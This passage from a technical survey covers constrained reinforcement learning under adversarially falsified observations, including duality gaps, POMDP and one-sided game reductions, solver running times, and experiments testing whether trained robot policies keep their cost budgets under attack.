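For $\lambda$ up to 3, the maximum is the larger of $1 + \lambda/4$, at $b = 0$, and $2 - 3\lambda/4$, at $b = 1$. These are equal at $\lambda = 1$, which gives a dual value of 1.25. The best memoryless policy within the budget has a total reward of only 1, even though turning left twice has zero cost and so is strictly within the budget. Discounting multiplies the two-step totals by the same factor and does not close the gap.

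Gradient methods can also get stuck on this problem. At $\lambda = 0.9$, always turning right has a penalised reward of 1.325, compared with 1.225 for always turning left. But if a policy that always turns left is changed to turn right with any small probability, its penalised reward falls.

The practical remedy is again to draw one policy at the start of each run. Here, drawing "always right" with probability 1/4 earns the full 1.25. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities instead gives $b = 1/4$ at each fork and a reward of only about 0.69. In 2024 tests by Kitamura and colleagues, averaging the action probabilities of successive policies similarly did not lead to a near-optimal policy, even in an ordinary CMDP.

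### One adversary or two

Duality under false reports also depends on having two separate adversaries in the penalised objective. A simpler approach is to let one adversary attack "reward minus $\lambda$ times cost", as in

$$\min_{\nu}\,\Big[V_r^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi \circ \nu}(\mu) - \kappa\big)\Big].$$

This single adversary is weaker because the false reports that reduce the reward most may not be the ones that raise the cost most, so it has to compromise. The table shows the effect of each deterministic adversary on the junction policy that is optimal under true reports, with $\lambda = 2$ and both states confusable.

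| Reports when clear / blocked | Reward | Cost | Reward − 2 × (cost − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear / blocked | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| clear / clear | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| blocked / clear | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| blocked / blocked | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| two separate adversaries | 2 | 5 | −6 |

A single adversary does best by swapping the reports, which gives a value of −2. Two adversaries can combine the lowest reward with the highest cost, which gives −6. For any memoryless policy at this junction, the penalised value with $\lambda = 2$ is $2 - 5|p-q|$ under one adversary and $2 - 10|p-q|$ under two, so the penalty for reacting to reports is half as large with one adversary.

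The error can be more serious when $\lambda$ is smaller. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the single adversary prefers to report "blocked" every time, which cuts the reward to 2 and leaves the cost at 1. A training method that raises $\lambda$ when the measured cost exceeds the budget would measure a cost of exactly 1 and leave $\lambda$ unchanged, although other false reports could raise the cost to 5. The method therefore has to measure the cost under an adversary whose only aim is to maximise it.

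A policy that ignores reports has the same value with one adversary as with two, so the number of adversaries does not affect the optimum at the two-lie junction. In general, the dual value with one adversary is at least as high as with two, so using one adversary can overstate the reward a safe policy can guarantee.

### Opponents that change the dynamics

Li and colleagues (2023) and *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries* (2026) study constrained games in which an opponent changes the dynamics. Like the SA-CMDP, these games have a budget and an adversary, but the adversary acts on the world rather than on what the agent observes. In the junction example, it might block a clear junction just as the vehicle enters. A vehicle that goes with probability 0.2 whatever it sees would then have a cost of 2, twice its budget, while no false report could raise its cost above 1.

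## Using partially observable models and games to compute policies

Replacing the cost limit with a penalty on cost turns the SA-CMDP into a series of unconstrained problems. In each one, an adversary still falsifies the agent's observations of the state, and the agent must act on them. Partially observable models describe what the agent can infer from these observations, and game solvers can compute policies with guaranteed values, at least for short tasks or small models.

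### Fixing the adversary

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations with fixed probabilities given the true state. Zhang et al. (2021) prove that the adversary's reports in an SA-MDP are observations of this kind if the adversary commits to a memoryless rule $\nu$, where $\nu(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$. Adding a cost and a budget gives a constrained POMDP.

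An SA-CMDP corresponds to a family of constrained POMDPs, one for each reporting rule. The agent needs a single policy whose cost stays within budget in every member of the family. The policy's guaranteed reward is the lowest it earns in any member.

Solving one member gives an upper limit on that guarantee. Let $R(\nu)$ be the best reward within the budget when the agent knows $\nu$. A robust policy is also within budget under $\nu$, so it cannot guarantee more than $R(\nu)$. In the two-lie junction, $R(\nu)$ is 6 for the honest adversary and also for the one that swaps the reports, because an agent that knows about the swap can undo it. For the adversary that always reports "blocked", $R(\nu)$ is 2, which is the most any robust policy can guarantee.

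A policy computed for one member can fail badly in another. The best policy against the swap always goes when the report is "blocked", so under accurate reports its cost is 5. Zhang and colleagues give a small grid world in which false reports repeatedly lead an ordinary agent into a trap. SARSOP, a POMDP solver, found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward against the same adversary, but that policy has no guarantee against a different adversary.

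### Beliefs when the reporting rule is known

An agent that cannot see the state can keep a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. After action $a$ and report $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{\nu(o \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} \nu(o \mid s'') \sum_s p(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)} .$$

If the agent knows $\nu$, the belief contains everything in its history that matters for the future. The agent also always knows its belief, so a constrained POMDP is a CMDP whose states are beliefs. This CMDP is difficult to solve because there can be a new belief for every history.

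Two methods for CMDPs also apply here. For short tasks, a linear program can have one variable for each sequence of reports and actions, because reward and cost are linear in the probabilities with which the agent follows each sequence. With two reports and two actions, ten steps require about 1.4 million variables. The other method uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary POMDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, which a solver such as SARSOP can handle approximately. A search then adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds one policy just over the budget and one just under it, and the agent picks one of the two at random at the start of each run.

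For example, suppose the vehicle's sensor randomly misreports each state 10% of the time, and the vehicle's model includes this error rate. Its belief that the junction is blocked is then 0.1 after "clear" and 0.9 after "blocked". Going is worth $1 - \lambda \Pr(\text{blocked})$, so $\lambda$ sets a threshold on the belief. At $\lambda = 1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, the vehicle is indifferent between going and not going after "blocked". Always going after "clear" and going with probability 1/9 after "blocked" meets the budget of 1 exactly and earns about 5.56. Against the worst two-lie adversary, the same policy has a cost of 5.

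### Why Bayes' rule needs an assumption about the adversary

The update formula contains $\nu$, which the agent in an SA-CMDP does not know. If the agent receives the report "clear" at the two-lie junction, the junction is certainly clear if the adversary is honest and certainly blocked if the adversary swaps the reports. If the adversary always reports "clear", the probability that the junction is blocked stays at 1/2. Without an assumption about the adversary, the agent can't narrow this probability down at all.

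The agent's observations are more informative if the adversary can only raise false alarms. A report of "clear" is then always true. After a report of "blocked", the probability that the junction really is blocked is $1/(1+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the adversary misreports a clear junction. This probability lies between 1/2 and 1, but the agent still doesn't know its exact value.

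The agent cannot be sure from past reports whether the current one is true, because an adversary can report honestly for a while to gain the agent's trust. If the adversary has a memory, $\nu$ also depends on the adversary's history, which the agent would have to infer as well.

The agent can always keep track of which states are possible. If $K$ is the set of possible states before action $a$, then after report $o$ the new set is

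$$K' = \{\, s' : o \in B(s') \text{ and } p(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in K \,\}.$$

For a rule that forbids unsafe states altogether, this is enough: the agent needs an action that is safe from every state in $K$. An expected-cost budget also depends on how likely each state is. (With camera images even ordinary beliefs are hard to maintain, as Wu and colleagues point out, so deep reinforcement learning usually relies on the last few observations instead.)

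### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP has hidden states and some probabilities that are known only to lie within a given set. Zhang and colleagues describe the SA-MDP as a kind of robust POMDP with uncertain observations, whereas the earlier robust POMDPs they cite have uncertain transitions. But a model with uncertain observations can be rewritten as one with uncertain transitions and ordinary observations, as Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*.

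Their main result is that the value of a robust POMDP depends on two assumptions that earlier papers often left implicit. One is "stickiness", which determines when the opponent's choices become permanent. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, so the choice sticks from the start, while wind changes from moment to moment, so nothing sticks. In a fully observable model with $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty, the two cases have the same value. With hidden states, the values may differ. In one example, the agent can guarantee $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ if all choices stick and $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ if none do.

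False reports can produce the same effect, as in the two-step game of Kaplowitz and colleagues. The agent first goes left, which leads to $y$ or $z$, or right, which leads to $x$ or $y$. It can then bet 2 that the state is $y$. Declining the bet costs 1 in $y$ and nothing in $x$ or $z$. The adversary can misreport $y$ only as $z$.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose left or right, and bets only after a report that must have come from $y$, which is "$y$" after going left and "$z$" after going right. If the adversary always reports $y$ truthfully, the agent averages 1 on the left and −0.5 on the right. If it always misreports $y$, these averages are swapped. The agent therefore averages 0.25 overall against every fixed reporting rule. An adversary that can change its rule after seeing the first move will misreport $y$ on the left and report it truthfully on the right, so the agent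 averages −0.5. Against such an adversary, the most the agent can guarantee is 0, as before.

A designer concerned about a miscalibrated sensor can assume that the reporting rule stays fixed, and may get a better guarantee as a result. If the concern is a deliberate attacker, it is safer to assume that the rule can change at any time.

The other assumption is the order of play, meaning whether the opponent sees the agent's latest action before choosing. In one example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent's value is 150 if the opponent chooses first and 30 if the agent chooses first. In an SA-CMDP, the adversary picks each report after seeing the result of the agent's previous action and before the agent acts again.

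Bovy and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy always exists if the task has a fixed number of steps. They leave the infinite discounted case open for robust POMDPs in general. The existence results for finite SA-CMDPs cover that case, because the adversary can choose from only finitely many reports.

### How hard it is to compute a defence

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that computing the best attack is much easier than computing the best defence. An attacker who knows the model and the agent's policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time, even if it can tamper with states, actions and (finitely many) rewards as well as observations. Computing the best defence against false observations is NP-hard.

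The proof starts from any POMDP in which each state $s$ produces a single observation $o(s)$. It sets $B(s) = \{o(s)\}$, so the adversary has only one permitted report in each state and no real choice. The best defence is then the best policy for the POMDP, and known hardness results for POMDPs apply:

- For deterministic memoryless policies, finding one within $\varepsilon$ of the best is NP-hard. The proof does not give a horizon for this case.
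- For randomised memoryless policies with an infinite discounted horizon, finding an exactly optimal one is NP-hard.

As worded, the proposition covers approximation for all "Markovian" policies, but the results cited in its proof do not show that approximating the best randomised policy is hard.

The problem is just as hard when the adversary is always allowed to report the true state, as it is with a perturbation ball. The adversary in the construction usually has to lie, but we can change this by letting $B(s)$ contain every state that produces the same observation as $s$. The adversary can then hide all differences within each group of states that share an observation by always reporting the same member, so no policy can guarantee more than the best POMDP policy earns. The agent can achieve that much by treating all reports from a group alike.

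The results carry over to SA-CMDPs. If no step costs more than $C$, no policy can cost more than $C/(1-\gamma)$, so a budget of that size rules out no policy. When the objective is the worst-case reward, an algorithm that solved every SA-CMDP would therefore also solve every SA-MDP. If the objective is instead the reward under true reports, such a budget leaves an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. The constraint is the source of difficulty in that case, because the same construction shows that deciding whether any policy meets the budget is as hard as deciding whether a POMDP has a policy with at most that cost.

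The paper's other kinds of attack move the process to a different state (state attacks), replace the agent's action (action attacks) or change the reward it receives (reward attacks). Defence against these is tractable provided the agent sees the true state and, if there are reward attacks, only finitely many rewards are possible. If the attacker aims to minimise the agent's reward, an optimal memoryless defence can then be computed in polynomial time. With a fixed number of steps, this also holds for attackers with other aims. Both sides know the current state, and the attacker sees the agent's action before interfering with it, so one can work backwards from the last step and neither side needs to randomise. These results assume no cost budget. Adding one turns such attacks into robust constrained problems, for which working backwards is no longer enough.

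NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some problems with false reports have an easy solution. McMahan and colleagues tested a ten-by-ten grid with lava, where an attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions. The agent's total reward over 20 steps fell from 3 to −100 under false reports and to −160 under action attacks. With the computed defence, the agent took a path between the two regions and still earned 3.

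The same idea works with a budget. A state is trusted if $B(s) = \{s\}$. If a run starts in a trusted state and the agent uses only actions that are certain to lead to other trusted states, the adversary can never misreport the state. The best such policy solves an ordinary CMDP and can be found with a linear program. It meets the budget under every adversary, although a policy that risks entering states where the adversary can lie may earn more reward.

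### Turning false reports into a one-sided game

A one-sided partially observable stochastic game has one player who sees everything and another who receives only observations. Research on these games began with pursuit and security problems. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) solves games in which the evader always knows where the pursuers are. The values of these games depend on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, not on the full history of moves. In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Horák et al. (2017) then adapted a faster POMDP method to one-sided games in general.

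An SA-MDP almost fits this form, with the adversary as the informed player. In the standard one-sided game, as *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) defines it, both players choose their actions simultaneously, but in an SA-MDP the agent must see the report before it acts. Kaplowitz and colleagues solve this by splitting each step into two moves.

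1. Every true state $s$ gets a twin $\bar{s}$. The game starts in an original state.
2. In $s$, the adversary chooses a report from $B(s)$. The agent has only a dummy action.
3. The game moves to $\bar{s}$, and the agent observes the report.
4. In $\bar{s}$, the agent chooses a real action $a$, and the adversary has only a dummy action.
5. The game moves to an original state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent observes a marker that shows only that a new step has begun.

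There are now two moves per step, so the discount factor for each move is $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The agent receives its reward on the second move, after one discount too many, so the reduction divides the reward by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The reward at step $t$ then contributes

$$(\sqrt{\gamma})^{2t+1} \cdot \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\sqrt{\gamma}} = \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

as it should. The junction becomes a game with four states and a discount factor of about 0.949 per move, in which going earns about 1.054.

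Each strategy in the SA-MDP corresponds to exactly one permitted strategy in the game, and corresponding pairs of strategies give the same reward. If neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy in the game, the same is true in the SA-MDP.

The constraints in Kaplowitz and colleagues' "constrained" game only restrict which moves are available, and nothing in the game limits an expected cost. The adversary's options may depend on the true state. The agent's options must be the same in all states it cannot tell apart, since otherwise the agent could learn something about the state from its list of available actions.

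### Closing the gap between two bounds

The solver is a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) based on the algorithm in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020). For each belief $b$ about the true state, the game has a value $V^*(b)$, the most the agent can guarantee on average. HSVI keeps a lower and an upper bound on $V^*$ and narrows the gap between them at the beliefs that affect the value of the starting belief.

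The lower bound is stored as a set of vectors, each listing what one strategy guarantees from each true state. In the three-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$, always staying has the vector $(0, 100, 100)$, and moving once and then staying has $(100, 99, 0)$. To compute the lower bound at a belief, each vector's entries are averaged using the belief's probabilities as weights, and the highest average is the bound. Of these two vectors, the one for always staying gives the higher average if the three starting states are equally likely, and the one for moving once does if the run is certain to start in $S_1$.

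The upper bound consists of particular beliefs with a value that the agent cannot exceed there. Limits for other beliefs follow because $V^*$ is convex and cannot change too quickly from one belief to the next. Initially, the lower bound assumes the worst reward at every step and the upper bound assumes the best, which gives 0 and 100 in the example. The search then repeats the following procedure:

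1. At the current belief, solve a one-step game by linear programming, once with the lower bound as the value of the next belief and once with the upper bound.
2. Use the solutions to improve both bounds at this belief.
3. For each action and observation that could come next, multiply its probability by the amount by which the gap at the resulting belief exceeds the gap allowed there. Move to the belief with the largest product.
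4. When no gap is too large any more, go back along the path and improve the bounds again at each belief.
5. Start again from the initial belief, until its gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

The allowed gap grows with depth, because discounting makes later errors matter less. This lets the search stop after finitely many steps in an endless game.

The solver updates beliefs with Bayes' rule, using the adversary's strategy from the one-step game in place of the unknown $\nu$. The agent does not need to know any belief to act. It plays the strategy associated with a lower-bound vector, and each action and report determines the next vector. A vector's entries hold against every permitted adversary, so the guarantee remains valid if the real adversary behaves differently from the one in the calculation.

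### Running times

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the solver on randomly generated decision trees with four actions per step, using one core of a laptop processor. Depth is the number of steps, and an exploration is one pass down the tree. The times up to depth 8 are averages over five random games.

| Depth | States | Time in seconds | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 | 6 |
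| 4 | 743 | 0.08 | 28 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 | 257 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 | 2,564 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 | 18,000 |

The paper reports that running time grows 20 to 30 times for every two extra steps. In the table, it grows by a factor of about 18 from depth 4 to 6, 35 from 6 to 8, and 42 from 8 to 10, so the growth may be speeding up. At a factor of 40, depth 12 would take about a day. Memory is the tighter limit, because the run at depth 10 used 8.6 gigabytes and a tree two steps deeper has about 16 times as many states.

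However, the difficulty depends on more than depth. The 12-decision version of Freeway took only 2.07 seconds because the program first merged states that behave identically. That left 5,242 groups of histories to consider, compared with 87,375 for a random tree of depth 8.

Long-term tasks are also harder because the theoretical condition for the search to stop becomes stricter as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards differ by at most 1, each update must cover a neighbourhood of beliefs with a radius below roughly $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2\,\varepsilon$, which is about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ at $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The solver did much better than this in practice, but Kaplowitz and colleagues still recommend it only for short and medium horizons. For tasks that end when the agent reaches a target, Tomásek et al. (2021), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path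 Games*, avoid discounting by solving a series of games with limited depth.

All these solvers assume that the adversary sees the true state, but an attacker who watches a car through its own camera also has imperfect information. In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) extend the method to games in which neither player sees everything, and prove that it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in finite time.

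### Alternating training for larger problems

Exact solvers cannot handle problems as large as a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues instead alternate between training the agent's neural network against the current adversary and training the adversary's network against the current agent. Because the agent faces a POMDP at each turn, they make its network recurrent so that it can use past reports.

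They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot and recorded the lowest average reward across six types of attack. An ordinarily trained agent with memory earned 5,696 without an attack and −513 under the worst one. Alternating training raised the worst-case reward to 716. Adding a penalty on variation raised it to 3,765, and that agent earned 5,359 without an attack. Memory alone was therefore of little use against the worst attack, and alternating training without memory reached only 33.

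Alternating training lacks the guarantees of a game solver and may never converge. At the two-lie junction, suppose each unit of cost carries a penalty of 2 and both sides always switch to an exact best response. Against honest reports, the vehicle learns to go on "clear" and wait on "blocked". The adversary responds by swapping the reports, so the vehicle learns to do the opposite. The adversary then becomes honest again, and the cycle repeats forever. Small updates can dampen such cycles but do not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

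### Adding a cost budget to a game solver

The solver of Kaplowitz and colleagues handles a single total, the reward. Giving it the reward $r - \lambda c$ and searching for the right multiplier $\lambda$ does not correctly include a budget, because the game then has only one adversary. The SA-CMDP needs one adversary for each total, and a single adversary is too weak, as shown earlier.

A hidden coin toss can provide both within a single game, as the following derivation shows. At the start, the game becomes a "reward run" with probability $w$ and a "cost run" otherwise. In a reward run the agent receives $r$ at each step, and in a cost run it receives $-c$. The adversary sees which kind of run it is, but the agent does not. The adversary can therefore minimise the reward in one case and maximise the cost in the other, while the agent has to use the same policy in both. The value of the game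 is

$$F(w) = \max_{\pi}\,\big[\, w\,W_r^{\pi}(\mu) - (1-w)\,W_c^{\pi}(\mu) \,\big],$$

where $W_r^{\pi}$ and $W_c^{\pi}$ are the worst-case reward and cost. This is the two-adversary Lagrangian with a price of $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The game is still one-sided and has twice as many states, so the existing solver applies.

Any policy within the budget has $W_c^{\pi}(\mu) \le \kappa$, so its guaranteed reward is at most

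$$\frac{F(w) + (1-w)\,\kappa}{w}.$$

If some history-dependent policy is strictly within the budget, then by strong duality the lowest of these limits over all $w$ equals the best guaranteed reward. For the two-lie junction with a budget of 1, three values of $w$ give the following results.

| $w$ | Price $\lambda$ | Best policy | $F(w)$ | Limit on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | always go | 2.5 | 6 |
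| 1/3 | 2 | any constant policy | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 3 | always wait | 0 | 3 |

The lowest limit is 2, which is the correct answer. The search would proceed as follows:

1. Solve the game with $w = 0$, so that every run is a cost run. This gives the lowest worst-case cost that any policy can achieve. If it is above $\kappa$, no policy is feasible.
2. Otherwise, try a value of $w$ between 0 and 1. If the resulting policy exceeds the budget, reduce $w$, and if it has budget to spare, increase $w$.
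3. When the search has narrowed $w$ down, take one policy just over the budget and one within it, and draw between them at the start of each run so that the expected worst-case costs average to $\kappa$.

The last step takes its figures from the solver's lower-bound vectors. Each vector has an entry for every state in both kinds of run, so it gives a guaranteed reward and an upper limit on the cost of the same policy. At the junction, always going guarantees a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, and always waiting has a reward and cost of 0. Choosing the policy of always going with probability 0.2, and the policy of always waiting otherwise, guarantees a reward of 2 within the budget of 1.

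Both $r$ and $c$ must be multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. In the original game, omitting this factor would scale every policy's reward equally, so the best policy would stay the same. With a budget, the omission matters because the solver would underestimate every cost, by about 5% at $\gamma = 0.9$, and policies with a cost of up to 1.054 would then appear to meet a budget of 1.

If the designer prefers to maximise the reward under true reports, the game can require the adversary to report truthfully in reward runs. A second kind of cost with its own budget would need a third kind of run.

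If the solver stops with a gap of $\varepsilon$, the bound on the guaranteed reward may be too high by $\varepsilon/w$, or $3\varepsilon$ at $w = 1/3$. The search also has to solve a game for each value of $w$. Ten values at depth 10 would take about six hours at the speed in the table, not counting the extra states.

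## Checking a trained policy against its budget

For most robots, calculating the exact worst-case cost is infeasible. Researchers can instead run the policy while an attack falsifies its observations, and measure the cost. A cost above the budget shows that the policy violates it, but a cost below the budget may only mean that the attack was weak.

Anyone judging a claim that a policy keeps its budget can check six things, in this order:

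1. Training and testing use the same model, including the perturbation set, cost function, budget and episode length.
2. The test includes the strongest available cost-seeking and reward-seeking attacks, with random noise for comparison.
3. The radius $\epsilon$ covers a range that extends beyond the value used in training.
4. The results cover several policies trained from different random seeds.
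5. Reward appears beside cost, both with and without an attack.
6. The test distinguishes the expected discounted cost, which the budget limits, from the undiscounted cost of an episode, which most experiments measure.

### The founding experiment

Liu and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2022, with simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the safe region. The standard training method, PPO-Lagrangian, raises a penalty on cost when the measured cost exceeds a limit, here 5. The researchers trained policies with each method from five random seeds and ran each policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The attack radius was the same in training and testing.

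In Car-Run at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the cost-maximising attack raised the standard policy's mean cost from 0.16 to about 184 per episode. Episodes last 200 steps, so the car was violating the constraint for most of each one. The policy's reward also rose, from 561 to 625.

The proposed defence, adversarial training, runs the attack while collecting training data, so the penalty responds to the cost under attack. The table compares the standard policies with policies trained against the cost-maximising attack. The second column gives the standard policy's cost under the cost-maximising or reward-maximising attack, whichever is higher.

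| Task | Standard: reward, no attack | Standard: cost under attack | Defended: reward, no attack | Defended: cost, cost-maximising attack | Defended: cost, reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 184 | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 79 | 263 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 121 | 615 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 89 | 270 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 24 | 310 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
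| Ant-Circle | 187 | 81 | 122 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

Adversarial training cut the cost under attack in every task, but only the Car-Run policy kept its mean episode cost below 5 under both attacks. The training also reduced reward in the absence of an attack, by 10% to 24% in the Run tasks and by 35% to 56% in the Circle tasks. The loss may be larger in the Circle tasks because a policy that follows the circle closely has to pass near the edge of the safe region, where a small error in its observed position matters most.

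Three other training methods had the same vulnerability as PPO-Lagrangian. Their policies incurred almost no cost without an attack but high cost under one. For example, an attack raised the Car-Circle cost of a policy trained with CVPO, another method for constrained problems, from 0.02 to 98.

### Why the smoothness penalty did worse

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the KL smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues use. The penalised policies kept most of their unattacked reward, 534 in Car-Run and 436 in Car-Circle. But under the cost-maximising attack, their costs were about 14 in Car-Run and 126 in Car-Circle, where the standard policy's cost under the same attack was less than a third as high.

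One likely reason is that the penalised policies are trained on runs with true observations. Their cost in those runs is already close to zero, so the penalty does not reflect the harm an attack could do.

Two variants, which applied the penalty to false observations chosen by the cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks, often failed to learn the task. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward-maximising attack selects observations that lead the agent to earn more. The penalty then pulls the agent's response to them towards its action in the true state, which earns less, so the agent learns to avoid rewarding behaviour. In Drone-Run, this produced policies with a reward of 0.3 and a cost of zero under every attack, which would pass any test that measured only cost. Liu and colleagues mark a policy as failed if its reward without an attack is below 30% of the standard policy's, and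 exclude it when they rank methods by safety.

A later test on a different problem gave a similar ranking. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, trained a simulated hybrid car to save fuel while keeping its battery charge within a permitted range. They perturbed the observed charge and speed with $\epsilon = 0.015$, and used four seeds and 50 episodes per attack. Under the reward-maximising attack, the cost was 10.3 for the standard policy, 6.2 for the policy trained against the cost-maximising attack, and 3.4 for the policy trained against the reward-maximising attack. The policies trained against attacks used about 2% more fuel when observations were accurate. The policies with a smoothness penalty had costs of 24 to 201 even without an attack, so their main problem was failing to learn the task.

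The results give only modest support for adversarial training. Under the cost-maximising attack, costs were 5.3 for the standard policy, 3.3 and 2.6 for the two defended policies, and 2.5 for a policy trained with random noise. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 1.2 to 4.8.

### Attacks that fail to find the violation

As at the junction, an attack on the reward alone did not reveal the problem in Car-Run. The standard policy's reward fell from 561 to 497, and its cost was zero. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* considers only this kind of adversary, so it leaves methods with a cost limit out of its comparison. Andam and colleagues also try to protect reward, but their large and varied population of attackers that adapt to the policy is a good design for any such test.

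Testing a policy with a cost-maximising attack can also miss violations. In Drone-Run, a policy trained with random noise had a cost of 0.04 under the cost-maximising attack but 33 under the reward-maximising one. In Car-Circle, with the same training method, an attack that only tries to change the agent's action as much as possible caused the highest cost, 104, compared with 71 and 95 for the other two.

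Liu and colleagues also tested mixtures of the cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks, and found that no weighting was consistently the strongest. They suggest that the best weighting depends on which learned critic is more accurate. A tester should therefore run several attacks and report the highest cost. Liu and colleagues also give an average over attacks, but this can hide a violation that occurs under only one attack.

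Random noise is one of the permitted adversaries, so the mean cost it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that had no access to the policy's network. In Drone-Run at $\epsilon = 0.10$, the attack caused a mean cost of 66 over 50 episodes, while uniform random noise caused 129 over 20 episodes. The attack was therefore far from the worst case.

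### Perturbations larger than those in training

Fan and colleagues also retested policies that Liu and colleagues released. The next table gives mean episode costs at $\epsilon = 0.10$, which is twice the training radius for the cars and four times the training radius for the drones.

| Training method | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| against the cost-maximising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
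| against the reward-maximising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| smoothness penalty on cost-maximising reports | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training gave little protection at these radii, and in Drone-Run the defended policies did worse than the standard one. These findings are consistent with the original results, because the original training did not cover errors this large. They show why testing at a single radius is not enough when the real size of the sensor error is uncertain. The Drone-Run test also lasted 300 steps, compared with 100 in the original experiment, so it differed from the training conditions in both error size and episode length.

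The smoothness penalty appears to perform best here, reversing the earlier ranking, but the evidence is weak. Each entry comes from a single trained policy. Liu and colleagues measured a cost of about 91 in Car-Circle for the method in the last row, at half the radius. A policy's worst-case cost cannot fall when the radius grows, so the figure of 0.8 probably means that the newer attack missed what the older one had found. Giving the attack access to the policy raised the cost only to 7.5. The penalty also reduced the unattacked reward in Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553.

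A safety margin seems to help at larger radii. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, one of the other methods in the original experiment. These policies drove more slowly than the standard policy and, without an attack, earned 7% to 15% less reward. Under attack, they had no cost up to $\epsilon = 0.10$, and at $\epsilon = 0.20$ their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy.

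### Linked perturbations

Xu and colleagues (2026) test TCRL's estimate of worst-case cost together with two restrictions on how the reward varies over time. They compare four training methods on four tasks, using ten seeds and 50 episodes, and report means and standard deviations. Their main attack links successive perturbations and is designed to lower the reward and raise the cost at the same time. In Ball-Circle, the only task with figures in the three-page conference version, the mean cost under this attack was 75.4 for the standard policy, 25.3 after training against the cost-maximising attack, and 3.8 for TCRL.

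The full results are less one-sided. In the table below, "defended" means trained against the unlinked cost-maximising attack.

| Task | Linked attack: standard | Linked attack: defended | Linked attack: TCRL | Unlinked attack: defended | Unlinked attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
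| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the linked attack in every task, though the difference was negligible for the cars. Under the unlinked cost-maximising attack, it had a higher cost than the defended policy in all four tasks. The unlinked attack also harmed TCRL more than the linked attack did, although the paper calls the linked attack "worst-case".

The rewards under attack are another reason to doubt that the linked attack came close to TCRL's worst case. The attack is meant to minimise the reward minus a weighted cost, with a weight below 1. An attacker can always report the true state, so exact minimisation could never leave this quantity higher than it would be without an attack. Yet TCRL's reward rose under attack in every task, by far more than its cost. In Car-Run it went from 760 to 900 while the cost was only 0.18. Xu and colleagues attribute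 the higher reward to their defence. The simpler explanation is that the attack steered these policies in the wrong direction, in which case the low costs are weak evidence that TCRL is robust.

The results table does not give the perturbation radius or compare results across different radii, so it is also unclear how large an error the policies can tolerate.

### Seeds and rare failures

The average cost over seeds can differ greatly from the cost of every individual policy. In Car-Run, Liu and colleagues report a cost of 25.7 with a standard deviation of 51.5 for one version of the smoothness penalty. If one of the five seeds had a cost of about 129 and the other four had zero, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly these. A designer deploys a single policy, so the useful result is that policy's cost or, if that is unavailable, the cost for each seed.

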